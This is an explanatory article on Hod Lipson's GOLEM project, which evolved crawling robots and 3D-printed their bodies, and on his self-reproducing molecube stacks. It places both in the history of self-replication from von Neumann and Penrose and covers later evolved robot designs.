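# Hod Lipson's work on evolved robot designs and self-reproducing machines

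## The idea of machines that design, build and copy machines

Hod Lipson is a roboticist at Columbia University. In 2000, when he and Jordan Pollack were at Brandeis University in Massachusetts, they reported in *Nature* that a computer program had evolved the designs of a few small crawling robots and that a 3D printer had made their bodies. In 2005, at Cornell University, Lipson and three colleagues reported in the same journal that a stack of motorised cubes had assembled a copy of itself from cubes that people supplied. Both results bear on how much of a robot's design and construction people can leave to machines.

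Lipson's cubes grew out of work on self-replication, which goes back to the 1940s and mostly concerns machines that copy an existing design. His printed robots come from a separate tradition, evolved design, in which a computer searches for the design. Until 2000, researchers in that field built the results by hand or not at all.

### Von Neumann's question

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could copy itself. Sipper (1998), in *Fifty Years of Research on Self-Replication*, explains that von Neumann wanted to understand the logic of copying and did not intend to build a working machine at the level of biochemistry. To exclude cases such as a crystal in a solution, which in a way also makes more of itself, he required that his machine be able to pass on mutations as well as copy itself. Taylor and Dorin (2020), in *From Idea to Reality*, attribute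 this requirement to his hope that machines which reproduce and vary would, over generations, become complex enough to solve hard problems in science and engineering.

Von Neumann used three units and a tape to avoid an infinite regress, in which a machine that copies itself from a plan seems to need a plan that includes the plan, and so on without end. Unit A builds, unit B copies and unit C controls the other two. The tape φ(X) describes a machine X. Given φ(X), unit A builds X, and unit B copies the tape without interpreting it, as a photocopier would copy a recipe. Unit C runs A and B in order. When the whole machine, A + B + C, is given the tape φ(A + B + C), it builds another A + B + C, copies the tape and attaches the copy to the new machine, which can then do the same.

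The regress disappears because the tape never has to describe itself. Cells use DNA in the same two ways, as instructions to carry out and as text to copy, but biologists discovered this only in the decade after von Neumann's work. The scheme also allows mutation, as he required. If the tape describes another device D, the offspring have D too, and an accidental change to that part of the tape passes to their descendants.

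Von Neumann worked out the details only for a cellular automaton, an imaginary grid of squares, each in one of 29 states, which all change in step according to the states of their neighbours. Estimates of the machine's size range from 50,000 to 200,000 squares. For a physical version, Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, relay a complaint that the body would be a box of at least 32,000 parts, including vacuum tubes and motors. Decades after von Neumann, Suthakorn and Chirikjian (2006), in *Toward Self-Replication of Robot Control Circuitry by Self-Inspection*, knew of no robot on his plan before a prototype by their own students, who meant it to copy its control circuit and code but not the mechanical frame that did the work.

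Self-copying does not require a universal constructor, which can build anything that a tape describes, including itself. As Sipper recounts, Christopher Langton showed in 1984 that a loop of 86 squares could copy itself while being unable to build anything else. But anyone who wants a simpler replicator has to decide what counts as a part. Von Neumann warned that if the parts are too large and capable, "you lose the problem at the moment of defining it", and if they are too small, you get stuck on questions that come before the one you wanted to answer. Every physical replicator since has started from parts that somebody else made, so his warning is a fair test of each.

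### Penrose's blocks

*Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005), Cornell's announcement of the cubes, counted only two earlier physical devices that could replicate. The older was the work of Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist who wanted to know how simple a self-copying thing could be, since the earliest life must have been simple. In *Machine Is Designed to Reproduce Itself*, Penrose (1959) explained that he and his son Roger, the physicist, had not used prefabricated units such as wheels and photoelectric cells. They wanted plain bricks shaped so that a machine assembled from them could copy itself.

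He also set rules to exclude trivial successes. The machine must assemble its copy from simpler units nearby. The same units must allow more than one design. Only a design already present as a "seed" may be copied, and loose units must never start forming a machine by themselves.

The first version, from 1957, consists of two shapes of plywood block, A and B, on a track where they can slide but cannot pass each other. When the track is shaken from side to side, loose blocks knock together without joining. But if the track also holds a seed, an A and a B already hooked together, blocks that collide with it tip into position to hook up as well, and they form new pairs in the seed's arrangement. With the same loose blocks and the same shaking, an AB seed yields more AB pairs and a BA seed yields more BA pairs.

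In a later version, the seed itself splits. Each unit is now a small column with releasable hooks and a tilting piece, and the machine copies the direction of tilt. *A Universal Framework for Analysis of Self-Replication Phenomena* (Adams and Lipson, 2009) uses a notation that makes the process easy to follow, with U for a neutral unit and L for one that tilts left. Freitas and Merkle give Penrose's own account of the hooks.

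1. **U, LL, U.** The seed, two left-tilting units hooked together, stands between two neutral ones.
2. **LLL, U.** Shaking pushes a neutral unit against the seed. It takes on the leftward tilt and hooks on. In doing so it releases one of the two hooks that hold the seed together, and it sets a blocking device so that only one more unit can join.
3. **LLLL.** A fourth unit joins at the other end and releases the seed's second hook.
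4. **LL, LL.** Nothing now holds the middle, and the row comes apart into two pairs, each like the original.

Each pair contains one unit from the old seed and one new unit, so the seed does not survive intact. A right-tilting seed would have turned the same supply of units into right-tilting pairs.

Penrose's parts are about as simple as parts can be, and the mathematician Edward Moore, who built an exact copy of the basic model, found that it worked reasonably well. Their simplicity means that the machine does very little. Shaking brings the units together and provides the energy that the tilted ones store, and the track or the shape of the bases keeps them lined up. The seed contributes the pattern, which in this simple form amounts to a choice between left and right.

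### A robot made of Lego

The other device on Cornell's list came from Johns Hopkins University. In *Self-replicating robots for lunar development*, Chirikjian, Zhou and Suthakorn (2002) considered a factory light enough to launch to the Moon and able to copy itself using only lunar resources. Because the copies would also make copies, a single factory could grow exponentially into an industry. Their design had robots for digging and assembly, a plant to refine and cast materials, a solar power system, and electromagnetic rail guns to send goods away. They built only a simple prototype, a Lego robot that assembled another from ready-made modules. Adams and Lipson observe that it could do so only when the parts were in the right places and it had a track to run along.

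The same group's student robots of spring 2002 had human operators with remote controls, but by 2003 Jackrit Suthakorn, Andrew Cushing and Gregory Chirikjian had built one that ran without an operator. This later robot is better documented, and Freitas and Merkle reproduce its procedure. It has four parts: a controller, a left tread, a right tread and a gripper with sensors. It works on a surface of two by three metres, where people have painted guide lines and set out the parts of the replica. It follows a line to the right tread, grips it, follows another line to a silver spot where the new controller sits, and pushes the two together. It repeats this for the left tread and the gripper. Twenty seconds after completion, the new robot switches itself on, drives to the starting point and begins to build another copy. A copy took 135 seconds, and in more than 20 trials the builders saw only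 slight errors in a few, when someone had placed a part badly.

Unlike Penrose's blocks, this robot fetches its parts and joins them under its own power. But the parts are very large by von Neumann's standard. One of the four is a complete controller with the program already installed, so the robot never has to copy its own instructions, which von Neumann found the hardest part of the job.

Cornell's count of two was also too low. Taylor and Dorin describe a replicator that Homer Jacobson, a chemist at Brooklyn College, built from a model railway in 1958. His "organism" was a train of two cars on a siding. One carried the assembly instructions, and the other could sense passing cars and switch the points. Single cars of both types circulated on the main line. The pair on the siding selected one of each as they passed and diverted them onto the next siding, where they formed a second pair.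 The Cornell cubes' novelty was therefore narrower than the count implied. According to Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves*, earlier machines had worked in two dimensions or along a track, while the cubes could take on a range of three-dimensional shapes.

### Replication and reproduction

All these machines are meant to produce offspring identical to the parent, and some writers reserve the word replication for that. Sipper recommends using "replication" for making an exact duplicate and "reproduction" for a process that involves mutation or the mixing of parents' genes, and so leads to variety and eventually to evolution. He admits that most researchers use the two words interchangeably. *Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios, Adams and Lipson, 2005), for example, describes cubes that make near-identical copies as "self-reproducing".

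Adams and Lipson doubt that anyone can clearly separate replication from reproduction. No two physical objects are the same in every respect, so they treat strict replication as a limit that reproduction approaches as it becomes more accurate. The distinction also depends on whether one compares whole organisms or their genes. People reproduce without making replicas of themselves, but an unmutated gene in a child has exactly the same sequence as the parent's, so the information in that gene is replicated.

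The distinction matters here because perfect copying produces no new designs. A Penrose seed that makes no copying errors will produce pairs like itself until the loose units run out. For better designs to appear, offspring have to differ and some process has to favour the better ones.

### Designs that nobody drew

An evolutionary algorithm carries out that process in software. It starts with a population of candidate designs, often random ones. The program tests each candidate on a task and gives it a score, called its fitness. Selection makes fitter candidates more likely to become parents, which the program copies with small random changes, called mutations. Many versions also combine parts of two parents, which is called crossover. The new designs replace some or all of the old ones, and the cycle repeats. Someone has to decide how to score the designs but doesn't need to know beforehand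 what a good one looks like.

In 1994 Karl Sims used this method to evolve virtual creatures with bodies of jointed blocks in a simulated three-dimensional world with realistic physics. He evolved each creature's morphology, or body plan, together with the controller that drove it, which needed a parallel supercomputer. Taylor and Massey (2001), in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, rebuilt his system on ordinary PCs. They generally kept 300 creatures, and the best 60 passed unchanged into the next generation. To fill each of the other 240 places, the program drew two creatures and, nine times in ten, took the fitter as the parent. It copied that parent alone in 40% of cases and otherwise combined it with a second parent from the best 60. Then it applied about two mutations on average. A run of 50 to 100 generations took four to eight hours. The results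 included snake-like swimmers and others that moved like a corkscrew.

Taylor and Massey had difficulty scoring their creatures. They wanted creatures that kept swimming, so they rewarded the distance that a creature's centre of mass moved. Some creatures gave one strong push at the start and then drifted to a halt. Others began folded up and unfolded in one direction, which moved the centre of mass without any locomotion. Early in a run, these tricks outscored nearly everything else, and the population often got stuck on them. The experimenters could rule out each trick with a more careful formula, but each fix brought back some of the human design work that the method was supposed to save.

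Sims's creatures existed only in simulation. Researchers who worked with real robots had mostly evolved only the controller, for a body that people had designed and built, because loading a new controller is much easier than building a new body. Lipson and Pollack (2000), in *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms*, list a few partial exceptions. Lund had evolved some aspects of a robot's morphology, and Thompson had evolved physical electric circuits, though only for control. The earlier work closest to their own project was by Pablo Funes and Pollack, who had evolved whole Lego structures that stood up in reality as well as in simulation, but the structures did not move, and people had to assemble them brick by brick.

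### Two kinds of autonomy

Lipson and Pollack's central claim is that artificial life needs autonomy of design and fabrication as well as autonomy of power and behaviour. A machine has autonomy of power and behaviour if it carries its own energy and acts without an operator. This is the ordinary meaning of "autonomous" in robotics, and what the Johns Hopkins group meant when they used the word for their Lego robot. Living things control the means of their own reproduction, whereas engineers design and build even the robots that behave independently. Lipson and Pollack argue that artificial creatures could sustain their own evolution only if machines also produced the designs and made the bodies.

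A machine can have one kind of autonomy without the other. A robot vacuum cleaner that roams a house all day has a good deal of autonomy in its behaviour but none in its origin. A machine that a program designed and a printer made might only repeat one movement while somebody supplies the power.

Lipson and Pollack also had an economic reason for their interest in how robots are designed and made. Engineering teams are expensive, and a manufacturer can recover the cost only by making the same robot in great numbers, which they thought paid off only for toys, weapons and industrial systems such as cash machines. If design and manufacture cost little, each robot could be different. By 2000, evolutionary programs could produce designs, and additive fabrication, or 3D printing, could build complicated shapes layer by layer from a digital model. As far as Lipson and Pollack knew, nobody had connected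 the two.

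## The GOLEM project, which evolved robots and printed them

The program GOLEM (Genetically Organized Lifelike Electro Mechanics) designed the crawling robots of 2000. Lipson and Pollack gave it a set of parts, a simulated floor and one goal, to travel as far as possible. HPCwire (2000) reported that GOLEM evolved bodies and controllers together over several days. A 3D printer made the bodies for three of the designs.

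### Bars, motors and neurons

A GOLEM robot consists of bars, linear actuators and artificial neurons. The bars meet at ball joints that swivel freely. Three bars joined in a triangle form a rigid shape, while a chain of bars moves loosely, so the same parts can make frames, hinges or limbs. An artificial neuron responds to weighted signals from other neurons according to a threshold. If a neuron connects to a bar, the bar becomes a linear actuator, which lengthens and shortens as the neuron's output changes.

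The robots could repeat a pattern of movement, but they had no sensors, so they could not react to an obstacle or detect that they had tipped over.

GOLEM stored each robot as four lists of numbers:

- **Vertices:** the x, y and z coordinates of each point where bars meet.
- **Bars:** the two vertices that each bar connects, its relaxed length and its stiffness.
- **Neurons:** each neuron's threshold and the strength of its connections to all the neurons.
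- **Actuators:** which neuron drives which bar, and over what range of lengths.

Lipson and Pollack chose such elementary parts because a ready-made leg or wheel reflects its designer's assumptions about how a robot should move, and they wanted as few of those assumptions as possible. They acknowledged that earlier programs with larger components and more restricted body plans had reached acceptable designs sooner, but had excluded many others. In the extreme case, they wrote, a program would build with single atoms, constrained only by the laws of physics.

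### From an empty design to the first movement

Each run started with 200 empty robots, which had no bars or neurons. A robot's fitness was the net distance its centre of mass moved during 12 cycles of its neural network, so a robot that circled back to its starting point would score zero.

GOLEM then repeated one short routine. It picked a parent, with odds proportional to fitness, and made a mutated copy. It simulated the copy to find its fitness and put it into the population in place of a robot picked at random. There was no crossover, so every robot had a single parent. The program applied each type of mutation independently, with these probabilities:

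| Mutation | Probability |
|---|---|
| Slightly change the length of a bar or the strength of a neural connection | 0.1 |
| Add or remove a small dangling bar or an unconnected neuron | 0.01 |
| Split a vertex in two and add a small bar, or split a bar in two and add a vertex | 0.03 |
| Attach a neuron to a bar, or detach one | 0.03 |

If GOLEM had drawn once for each type of mutation, these odds would have left about 84% of the copies unchanged. It avoided this by mutating every copy at least once. A run usually lasted 300 to 600 generations and tested about 100,000 robots.

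Lipson and Pollack also tried other rules for choosing parents and replacing robots, and several gave equivalent results. When they ran GOLEM on a computer with 16 processors, simple robots finished their simulations sooner than complex ones and so reproduced sooner, which unintentionally biased the search towards simplicity.

Evolution started slowly because an empty robot can't move, and neither can a heap of bars without a working controller. To move, a robot needs a neural network whose output varies and a connection from that network to a bar. Lipson and Pollack illustrate one possible route. Mutations add a small bar, lengthen it, and then split it. Other mutations add two neurons, one at a time, and connect them in a loop. Finally, a mutation attaches one of the neurons to a bar, turning that bar into an actuator.

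The steps before the last one don't move the robot any distance, so selection cannot favour them and they have to accumulate by chance. This typically took several tens of generations. In an interview published by Gizmodo Australia, Lipson recalled that his first attempts, in 1998, began with "piles of junk". Eventually a motor in one of them was connected in a way that made it vibrate, and the pile began to move. From then on, designs differed in fitness, and any descendant that moved a little further had a better chance of reproducing.

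After that, the population branched into distinct groups in some runs, while most of the lineages died out in others. Lipson and Pollack illustrated the clearly different robots from one generation, which fell into two groups. Robots in one group lay flat on the ground, and those in the other had a raised structure.

### A simulator without momentum

GOLEM could test so many robots only because its simulation was simple. It treated motion as quasi-static, meaning the robot was in balance in every frame, as if it came to rest after each tiny movement.

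To calculate a frame, the simulator first changed the actuators' lengths, in increments of at most one centimetre. It then computed an energy for the whole structure, which rose when bars stretched or bent, when parts stood higher above the ground, and when they overlapped each other or the floor. It moved the vertices step by step to lower this energy until the structure settled. The model included static friction and the stiffness, density and strength of the printer's plastic.

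A simulated robot could crawl or walk slowly, but it could not jump, because jumping depends on momentum. Slow motion is easier to reproduce in a real machine, and the restriction also meant that a robot could not exploit the simulation by giving one strong push and coasting, as some of Taylor and Massey's swimmers had done. Lipson and Pollack also added random noise to the simulation, which prevented robots from balancing in positions that no real object could hold. They hoped the noise would also help the designs work when built.

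### Three printed robots

An evolved body was a set of points and lines, so a second program turned it into a solid model by combining generic designs that people had already drawn up for a bar, a ball joint and an actuator. A commercial 3D printer then built the model from thermoplastic in one piece, with each ball already inside its socket. Thin plastic supports between the moving parts broke away when the robot first moved.

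Somebody then snapped in standard stepper motors, and a microcontroller ran the evolved neural network to drive them. Lipson and Pollack wrote that, apart from the motors, the only human work was to inform the simulation about the "universe" of things that could be manufactured. People also set the goal, and informing the simulation covers a good deal, including the choice of parts, the properties of the plastic and the generic joints.

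The three robots, which HPCwire described as eight inches long, move in different ways:

- **The tetrahedron** bends like a hinge and pushes a central bar against the floor. It took 22 hours to print.
- **The arrow** has two limbs that push together while the central body retracts, and then the reverse. Seven neurons control this alternation. Printing took 12 hours.
- **The pusher** has a raised body, from which an actuator presses down on the floor and ratchets the robot forward. It drags a few apparently useless bars, which may keep it stable. Printing took 18 hours.

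Other robots that were only simulated shuffled sideways like crabs or moved forward by thrusting a left and a right limb alternately. Robots typically had around 20 building blocks, some of them redundant. Lipson and Pollack suggested that this redundancy might make a mutation less likely to be catastrophic.

The arrow's symmetry surprised them because nothing in the code specified or directly rewarded it. Their explanation is that a symmetric machine tends to move in a straight line and so covers a greater net distance. If that is right, the fitness measure rewarded symmetry indirectly, though nobody had intended it to.

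### How far they travelled

Lipson and Pollack compared each printed robot with its simulated original over the same 12 cycles. They scaled up the printed robots' measured distances to account for their smaller size.

| Robot | Simulated distance (cm) | Measured distance (cm) | Measured distance, scaled for size (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 38.5 | 35 | 38.4 |
| Arrow | 59.6 | 18 | 22.5 |
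| Pusher | 85.1 | 15 | 23.4 |

Lipson and Pollack wrote that the physical machines "faithfully reproduced" the behaviour of their virtual ancestors. This is true of how the robots moved, since all three used the same mechanical and control principles as in simulation. But only the tetrahedron matched its simulated distance, and distance was the only thing GOLEM had selected for. The arrow covered 38% of its simulated distance and the pusher 27%. Lipson and Pollack reported this mismatch and blamed limbs that slipped on the floor, which meant that the simulator's friction model was unrealistic.

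The robots also ranked differently once they were built. The pusher was the best of the three in simulation and the tetrahedron the worst, but on a real floor the tetrahedron went much further than either of the others. Three robots are too few to establish a pattern, but there is reason to expect one. A search that keeps the highest-scoring designs will keep some whose scores are too high because the simulator is wrong, along with the good ones. If the simulator overestimates the floor's grip, for example, a robot that relies on that grip can score well but move poorly on a real floor.

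Roboticists call the difference between a robot's behaviour in simulation and in reality the "reality gap", and the International Society for Artificial Life describes crossing it as notoriously challenging. GOLEM could not correct for this gap because it received no results from the printed robots. Lipson and Pollack wrote that the evolutionary process would eventually have to accept such feedback.

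### What other researchers made of it

The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote a commentary, "From Robot Dreams to Reality", for the same volume of *Nature*. Reasons to Believe, which argues for intelligent design, quotes his remark that the evolved machines were less complex than the human-designed printer needed to make them. Its *"Evolving" Robots Challenge Evolution* (2001) uses the experiment as evidence against biological evolution. Its list of the human choices in GOLEM is fair, but an engineering project whose goal and parts were chosen by people cannot show what evolution requires in nature.

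Maja Matarić, a roboticist at the University of Southern California, told HPCwire that designing a body and then manufacturing it was "an amazing feat". She thought it much less clear how a program could design a sensor and have it made. Lipson and Pollack planned to add sensors next.

Eiben, Bredeche and colleagues judged GOLEM more harshly in *The Triangle of Life* (2013). They called it a landmark but wrote that only the body had evolved, and that the printed robots had neither sensing nor a controller and so were not self-contained autonomous robots.

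They are right about the sensors but wrong about the evolution, because GOLEM selected bodies and neural networks as single units, and the arrow's alternating push depends on its evolved network. The complaint about the missing controller is harder to settle. Lipson and Pollack say the network ran on a microcontroller, but they don't say whether the robot carried it or mention a power source. HPCwire lists circuits among the robots' parts, which suggests at least some electronics were on board.

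As a better example of a complete robot, Eiben and colleagues cite a Lego machine that Henrik Lund described in 2003. Its body and controller had evolved together in simulation, and it had sensors and drove itself. But only the type of wheel and the positions of the wheels and sensors could vary, which allowed 825 combinations. Lund got a self-contained robot by giving up most of the freedom in body design that GOLEM allowed.

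Eiben and colleagues also objected that GOLEM used its printer only after evolution had stopped. They wanted every new robot to be physical. In their scheme, a robot begins as a new piece of code, made by mutating or combining the code of its parents. A printer or a group of robot modules then builds it. During an "infancy", it learns to control its body and must show that it performs well enough to have offspring. A robot like the pusher would have had to cope with a real floor at that stage. The scheme would be slow, since at GOLEM's printing speeds of 12 to 22 hours per body, one printer would need more than a century to make 100,000 robots.

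### Evolved bodies since GOLEM

Lipson and Pollack released GOLEM as a screensaver, according to Electronic Design. By 2003 they were working with Gregory Hornby on robots made of repeated modules, because it was unclear whether a search by small variations could produce designs complex enough for practical use. In their 2014 review, *Evolved Machines Shed Light on Robustness and Resilience*, Bongard and Lipson distinguish engineers who imitate the products of evolution, such as an animal's body, from those who imitate the process.

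The search for designs has become much faster. The University of Vermont describes software by David Matthews, Josh Bongard and others that identifies flaws in each design, such as a leg that is too long, and corrects them directly. It needs only a few rounds of testing and runs on a cheap personal computer. It produced a small walking robot that, like GOLEM's robots, could not sense its own body.

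Matthews also worked on the best-known recent robots of this kind, the legged metamachines from Sam Kriegman's laboratory at Northwestern University. In *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs*, Yu, Matthews and colleagues (2025) started from a much larger building block than a bar. Each module is a working robot, with two rods that rotate around a central sphere containing a motor, a battery and a circuit board. It is 62 centimetres long when extended and can roll, turn and jump alone. Two modules can join in 435 different ways, and up to five can form hundreds of billions of possible bodies.

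To search these bodies, Yu and colleagues trained a neural network on 500,000 random bodies to summarise any body in eight numbers. They then used Bayesian optimisation to look for good combinations of these numbers. This method builds a statistical model of how well untested bodies are likely to perform, tests a promising one and updates the model with the result. Each chosen body learned to walk in simulation by trial and error before it was scored.

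The team built three of the resulting designs, with three, four and five modules. On a flat surface, their order from fastest to slowest was the same as in simulation, which had not been true of GOLEM's robots. This is probably partly because the simulator varied friction, mass, module shape and motor strength between training episodes, so a controller that depended on one exact level of grip would have done badly. Outdoors, the metamachines crossed sand, mud, grass, gravel and tree roots. They could also jump and right themselves, which was impossible in GOLEM's simulated world.

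Kriegman calls the metamachines "the first robots to set foot outdoors after evolving inside of a computer". Northwestern University's *These robots are born to run — and never die* (2026), which quotes him, describes an algorithm that bred new designs by combining and mutating old ones. The scientific paper instead describes Bayesian optimisation, which doesn't combine or mutate parent designs, so the metamachines were designed by computer but evolved only in a loose sense.

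People also influenced the designs more than the word "evolving" suggests. The three-module robot came from trials in which the researchers favoured tall, symmetrical bodies, whereas GOLEM's arrow became symmetrical without any such instruction. The robot that kept moving after the researchers removed its legs had a hand-designed four-legged body. Each module has enough computing power to control itself, but a remote computer sent the commands over Wi-Fi "for convenience", so Eiben and colleagues' complaint about the controller also applies here.

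*Learning Purposeful Co-designs of Bio-inspired Quadrupedal Robots* (2026) describes a more reliable robot but allows less freedom of design. The robot, Dogger, always has four three-segment legs, and the software adjusts their geometry and the springiness of the knees along with the controller. One outdoor trial lasted 17 minutes without a fall or a reset. The energy use measurements, however, came from flat surfaces.

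For simplicity, Lipson and Pollack had GOLEM score each new body with the controller it had inherited, giving it no time to learn, a choice researchers still debate. A promising body with an unsuitable controller would score badly and might disappear. *Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential* (2025) reports that evolving bodies and controllers together tends to miss the bodies with the most potential. *Shaping the Evolutionary Dynamics of Robot Morphology via Adaptive Control Learning* (2026) found, in simulated soft robots, that how a program evaluates fitness matters more than which search method it uses. Stopping a controller's training too early can make the bodies that learn fastest look like the best ones. Both results concern how designs are scored, so a faster search alone would not solve the problem.

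The goal has also changed little. *Co-design is powerful and not free* (2025) notes that most research on designing bodies and controllers together is still about movement, and systematic work on robots that handle objects has barely begun.

Manufacturing has advanced less than design. People assemble the metamachines' modules from printed parts, motors and electronics, then join them with nuts and bolts. This takes more handwork than GOLEM's one-piece bodies did. "You can design crazy robots, but in the end you have to make them," Lipson told Smithsonian Magazine while he was at Cornell. A researcher at his current Columbia laboratory described the model project to the Financial Times, in *Can we make robots that eat other robots?*, as a machine that makes another machine, which then "just walks right out".

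## The cubes that built copies of themselves

Lipson's self-reproducing machine of 2005 was a stack of identical motorised cubes, called molecubes, that built a second stack from cubes people put within its reach. People had designed this machine, whereas GOLEM designed its robots but needed people to fit the motors.

### One molecube

A molecube is a plastic cube about 10 centimetres on a side. A cut across its long diagonal, the line through the centre between two opposite corners, divides it into halves, and a motor turns one half against the other around that line. Electromagnets grip neighbouring cubes or let them go. A microcontroller, a small computer on a chip, holds the complete program for building a copy. The version the group described two years later weighed 625 grams, according to the news feature *Simplicity may be key to robotic self-reproduction* (2007).

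Press accounts disagree about how far the halves turn. Live Science gives 90 degrees, but Discovery News' *Robot Replicates Itself* (2005) and Sprovieri's *Sci-Fi on the Way to Reality?* (2008) give 120, which the geometry requires. Three faces meet at each end of the cube's long diagonal. A 120-degree turn moves each face into the place of the next, so the cube regains its outline and lines up with its neighbours again, whereas a 90-degree turn would leave the corners sticking out.

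The 90-degree figure may come from watching the whole stack. When a cube's upper half turns 120 degrees relative to its lower half, its top face moves to the side. Any cubes attached to that face swing from upright to horizontal, so the tower bends at a right angle.

Each cube's microcontroller follows a schedule of motions that depends on the time and on contact with other cubes, as Sprovieri explains. A cube might, for example, turn 120 degrees when its sensors detect that its magnets have joined a cube on its right. No central computer directs the stack. Lipson told Owen (2005, *New Robot Reproduces on Its Own*) that the cubes also register the order in which they were assembled. Cubes with identical programs can therefore behave differently depending on their position in the stack. Lipson called the instructions "surprisingly simple" in a *New Scientist* report reproduced in Protein's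 *First Self-Cloning Robot*.

### How a stack made its copy

*Nature* ran a news story alongside the scientific paper. In it, von Bubnoff (2005), in *Robots master reproduction*, described how a stack of four cubes, the parent, made its copy:

1. **The base.** The parent bent over and set its own top cube on the table beside it. This cube became the base of the copy and left the parent with three.
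2. **The first additions.** The parent picked up a new cube from a feeding station, one of two fixed places where people supplied them, and stacked it on the base.
3. **Help from the copy.** One stack cannot reach over another of the same height. When the copy grew too tall for the parent, it bent down to receive the next cube and then stood up again.
4. **The end.** Two columns of four cubes stood next to each other.

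The process used four new cubes. Three went into the copy, and the fourth replaced the one that had moved from the parent to the copy. The new pairs in Penrose's later blocks also contained a piece of their parent.

A four-cube stack took about two and a half minutes to copy itself. The paper's figure caption, reproduced in the blog post *Robotics* (2005), describes a continuous process in which people only refilled the feeding stations. In *US robot builds copies of itself*, Pease (2005) reported for the BBC that a three-cube stack needed a little more than a minute. One extra cube therefore roughly doubled the time.

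Taller stacks are also harder to keep upright. A stack that bends at a right angle holds part of its weight out to one side, and Live Science lists toppling among the main design problems. Lipson thought more complex shapes were possible in principle but acknowledged that using more cubes would be difficult in practice.

A copy could make copies of its own. In *Evolved and Designed Self-Reproducing Modular Robotics*, Zykov, Mytilinaios and colleagues (2007) reported two physical machines that each reproduced for two generations.

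The machine depended on its table for power, which came from contacts in the surface and passed from cube to cube through their faces, so a stack could not move away and start a copy elsewhere. People supplied finished cubes, each with its motor, magnets and program already inside. The parent only had to put the cubes in the right arrangement, without transmitting any instructions to its copy.

People also had to place new cubes where the parent's programmed movements would reach them. Later in 2005, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) addressed this limitation with a machine that could replicate from blocks arriving at random, as *Machines making other machines* (2005) reported.

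### The search for other self-copying shapes

People had designed the four-cube stack and programmed its movements. Lipson's group also tried to use an evolutionary algorithm for both tasks, first in a 2004 conference paper, *Designed and Evolved Blueprints for Physical Self-Replicating Machines*, and then in the 2007 study.

GOLEM had evolved bodies and controllers together, but the 2007 search handled them in two stages. The program first looked for a flat arrangement of cubes with a suitable shape. The robot had to pick up loose modules around it, swivel to a target position and release them one by one to form an exact replica. The program then looked for a sequence of actions that would make the chosen shape do this. Splitting the problem made each search smaller, but a shape that seemed suitable in the first stage could still have no workable sequence of actions.

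The search produced three two-dimensional robots that could make complete replicas. They appear to have existed only in simulation. *Simplicity may be key to robotic self-reproduction* describes physical experiments that used three-dimensional machines designed by hand. A dispenser dropped cubes, and a line of connected cubes picked them up and swivelled to put them in place.

Victor Zykov, who led the study, said that evolving the movements of three-dimensional replicators was still very difficult. The team ran the physical experiments partly to show that such machines would be feasible. It had evolved some self-copying robots and built others, but apparently had not built any of the evolved ones.

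In 2005 Lipson told Weiss, a reporter for *Science News*, that his group had also simulated an F-shaped self-replicating robot but had not built it.

A separate simulation began without any design for a replicator. In *Spontaneous Emergence of Self-Replicating, Competing Cube Species in Physical Cube Automata*, Studer and Lipson used a cellular automaton, like von Neumann's imaginary grid, but chose rules that real molecubes could carry out. Simple self-replication emerged spontaneously and kept emerging. Penrose's rules for his blocks had forbidden replication from starting spontaneously, but Studer and Lipson wanted this result because they were interested in how replication might begin.

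### Repair, space travel and identical parts

The 2005 machine had no use except to copy itself, but Lipson's practical interest was in repair. Engineers usually make a robot last longer by making it sturdier, whereas animals last because their bodies repair themselves. In *Stuff of sci-fi nightmares?* (Connor, 2005), he said that to an engineer self-reproduction was "an extreme case of self-repair". A robot can repair itself by replacing a faulty module with a spare, and if it can assemble all its modules, it can replace the whole machine.

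Space was the obvious place to use this ability, since nobody can go to one of Jupiter's moons to repair a robot. Lipson also suggested to Pease that it could be used in mines and nuclear facilities, and to Weiss that it could be used to clear minefields. He imagined that a robot given an unexpected task might build a more suitable robot, which would then dismantle the original and reuse its parts.

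By 2007, Zykov had a more detailed plan that combined evolved design with self-assembly. A spacecraft would carry one or two assembled robots, with loose molecubes packed into any spare room. If something unforeseen went wrong, an evolutionary algorithm on board would find a body suited to the problem, and the robots would build it. The plan depended on evolving both three-dimensional machines and the movements to assemble them, which Zykov had said was still very difficult.

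The other part of the group's argument concerned the building blocks. Living things assemble enormous numbers of molecules from only 20 types of amino acid, and *Simplicity may be key to robotic self-reproduction* reports the suggestion that complex machines might also reproduce more easily if they consisted of many simple, identical units. Molecubes are identical but hardly simple, since each contains a motor and a computer. The comparison with amino acids is a better argument for using few kinds of part than for using molecubes.

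Lipson hoped to make robots from hundreds or thousands of modules and to shrink each module to between a millimetre and a micrometre. A later version was smaller, but its cubes still measured 66 millimetres on a side and weighed 200 grams, according to Festo's brochure *Molecubes* (2009). Festo, a German automation company, developed this third generation with Zykov and Lipson and presented it as a way to learn about programming and robotics. The cubes could also carry grippers and cameras, which the Cornell group had said would be fairly easy to add.

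Smaller self-copying machines also raised fears of "gray goo", a scenario in which tiny replicators multiply until they consume the planet. Owen asked Lipson about this, and he replied that computer viruses and genetically modified crops already carried the risks of artificial self-replication and that mechanical replicators were "far down the priority list". His own machine could not have run out of control, because it needed people to keep supplying cubes.

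### What other researchers thought in 2005

Most researchers journalists asked were impressed, though they often praised what the cubes might lead to. Pollack, who had worked with Lipson on GOLEM, called the machine "a tour de force of elegant engineering" and expected very flexible microscopic robots to follow. Adrian Bowyer, who studied self-replication at the University of Bath, thought it was a neat piece of work. He said the blocks could form interesting structures if somebody made them small, cheap and numerous.

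Mark Yim, who built modular robots at the University of Pennsylvania, thought molecubes might be better suited than earlier machines to copying complex devices. He was also interested in robots that change shape. He told Discovery News that in a collapsed building, a robot could take the form of a snake and later turn into a dome to protect a survivor. Such a robot would need to rearrange its modules but not copy itself.

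Gregory Chirikjian, whose group had built the self-copying Lego robot, was the main critic. He told Weiss that the Cornell machine assembled complex starting materials in a trivial way, and that a robot which turned simple parts into something more complex would be more impressive. This criticism repeats von Neumann's warning about large parts, and it is fair to the cubes. It also applies to Chirikjian's own robot, which had a ready-made controller, though that robot had to join parts with different functions, while the cubes were all alike.

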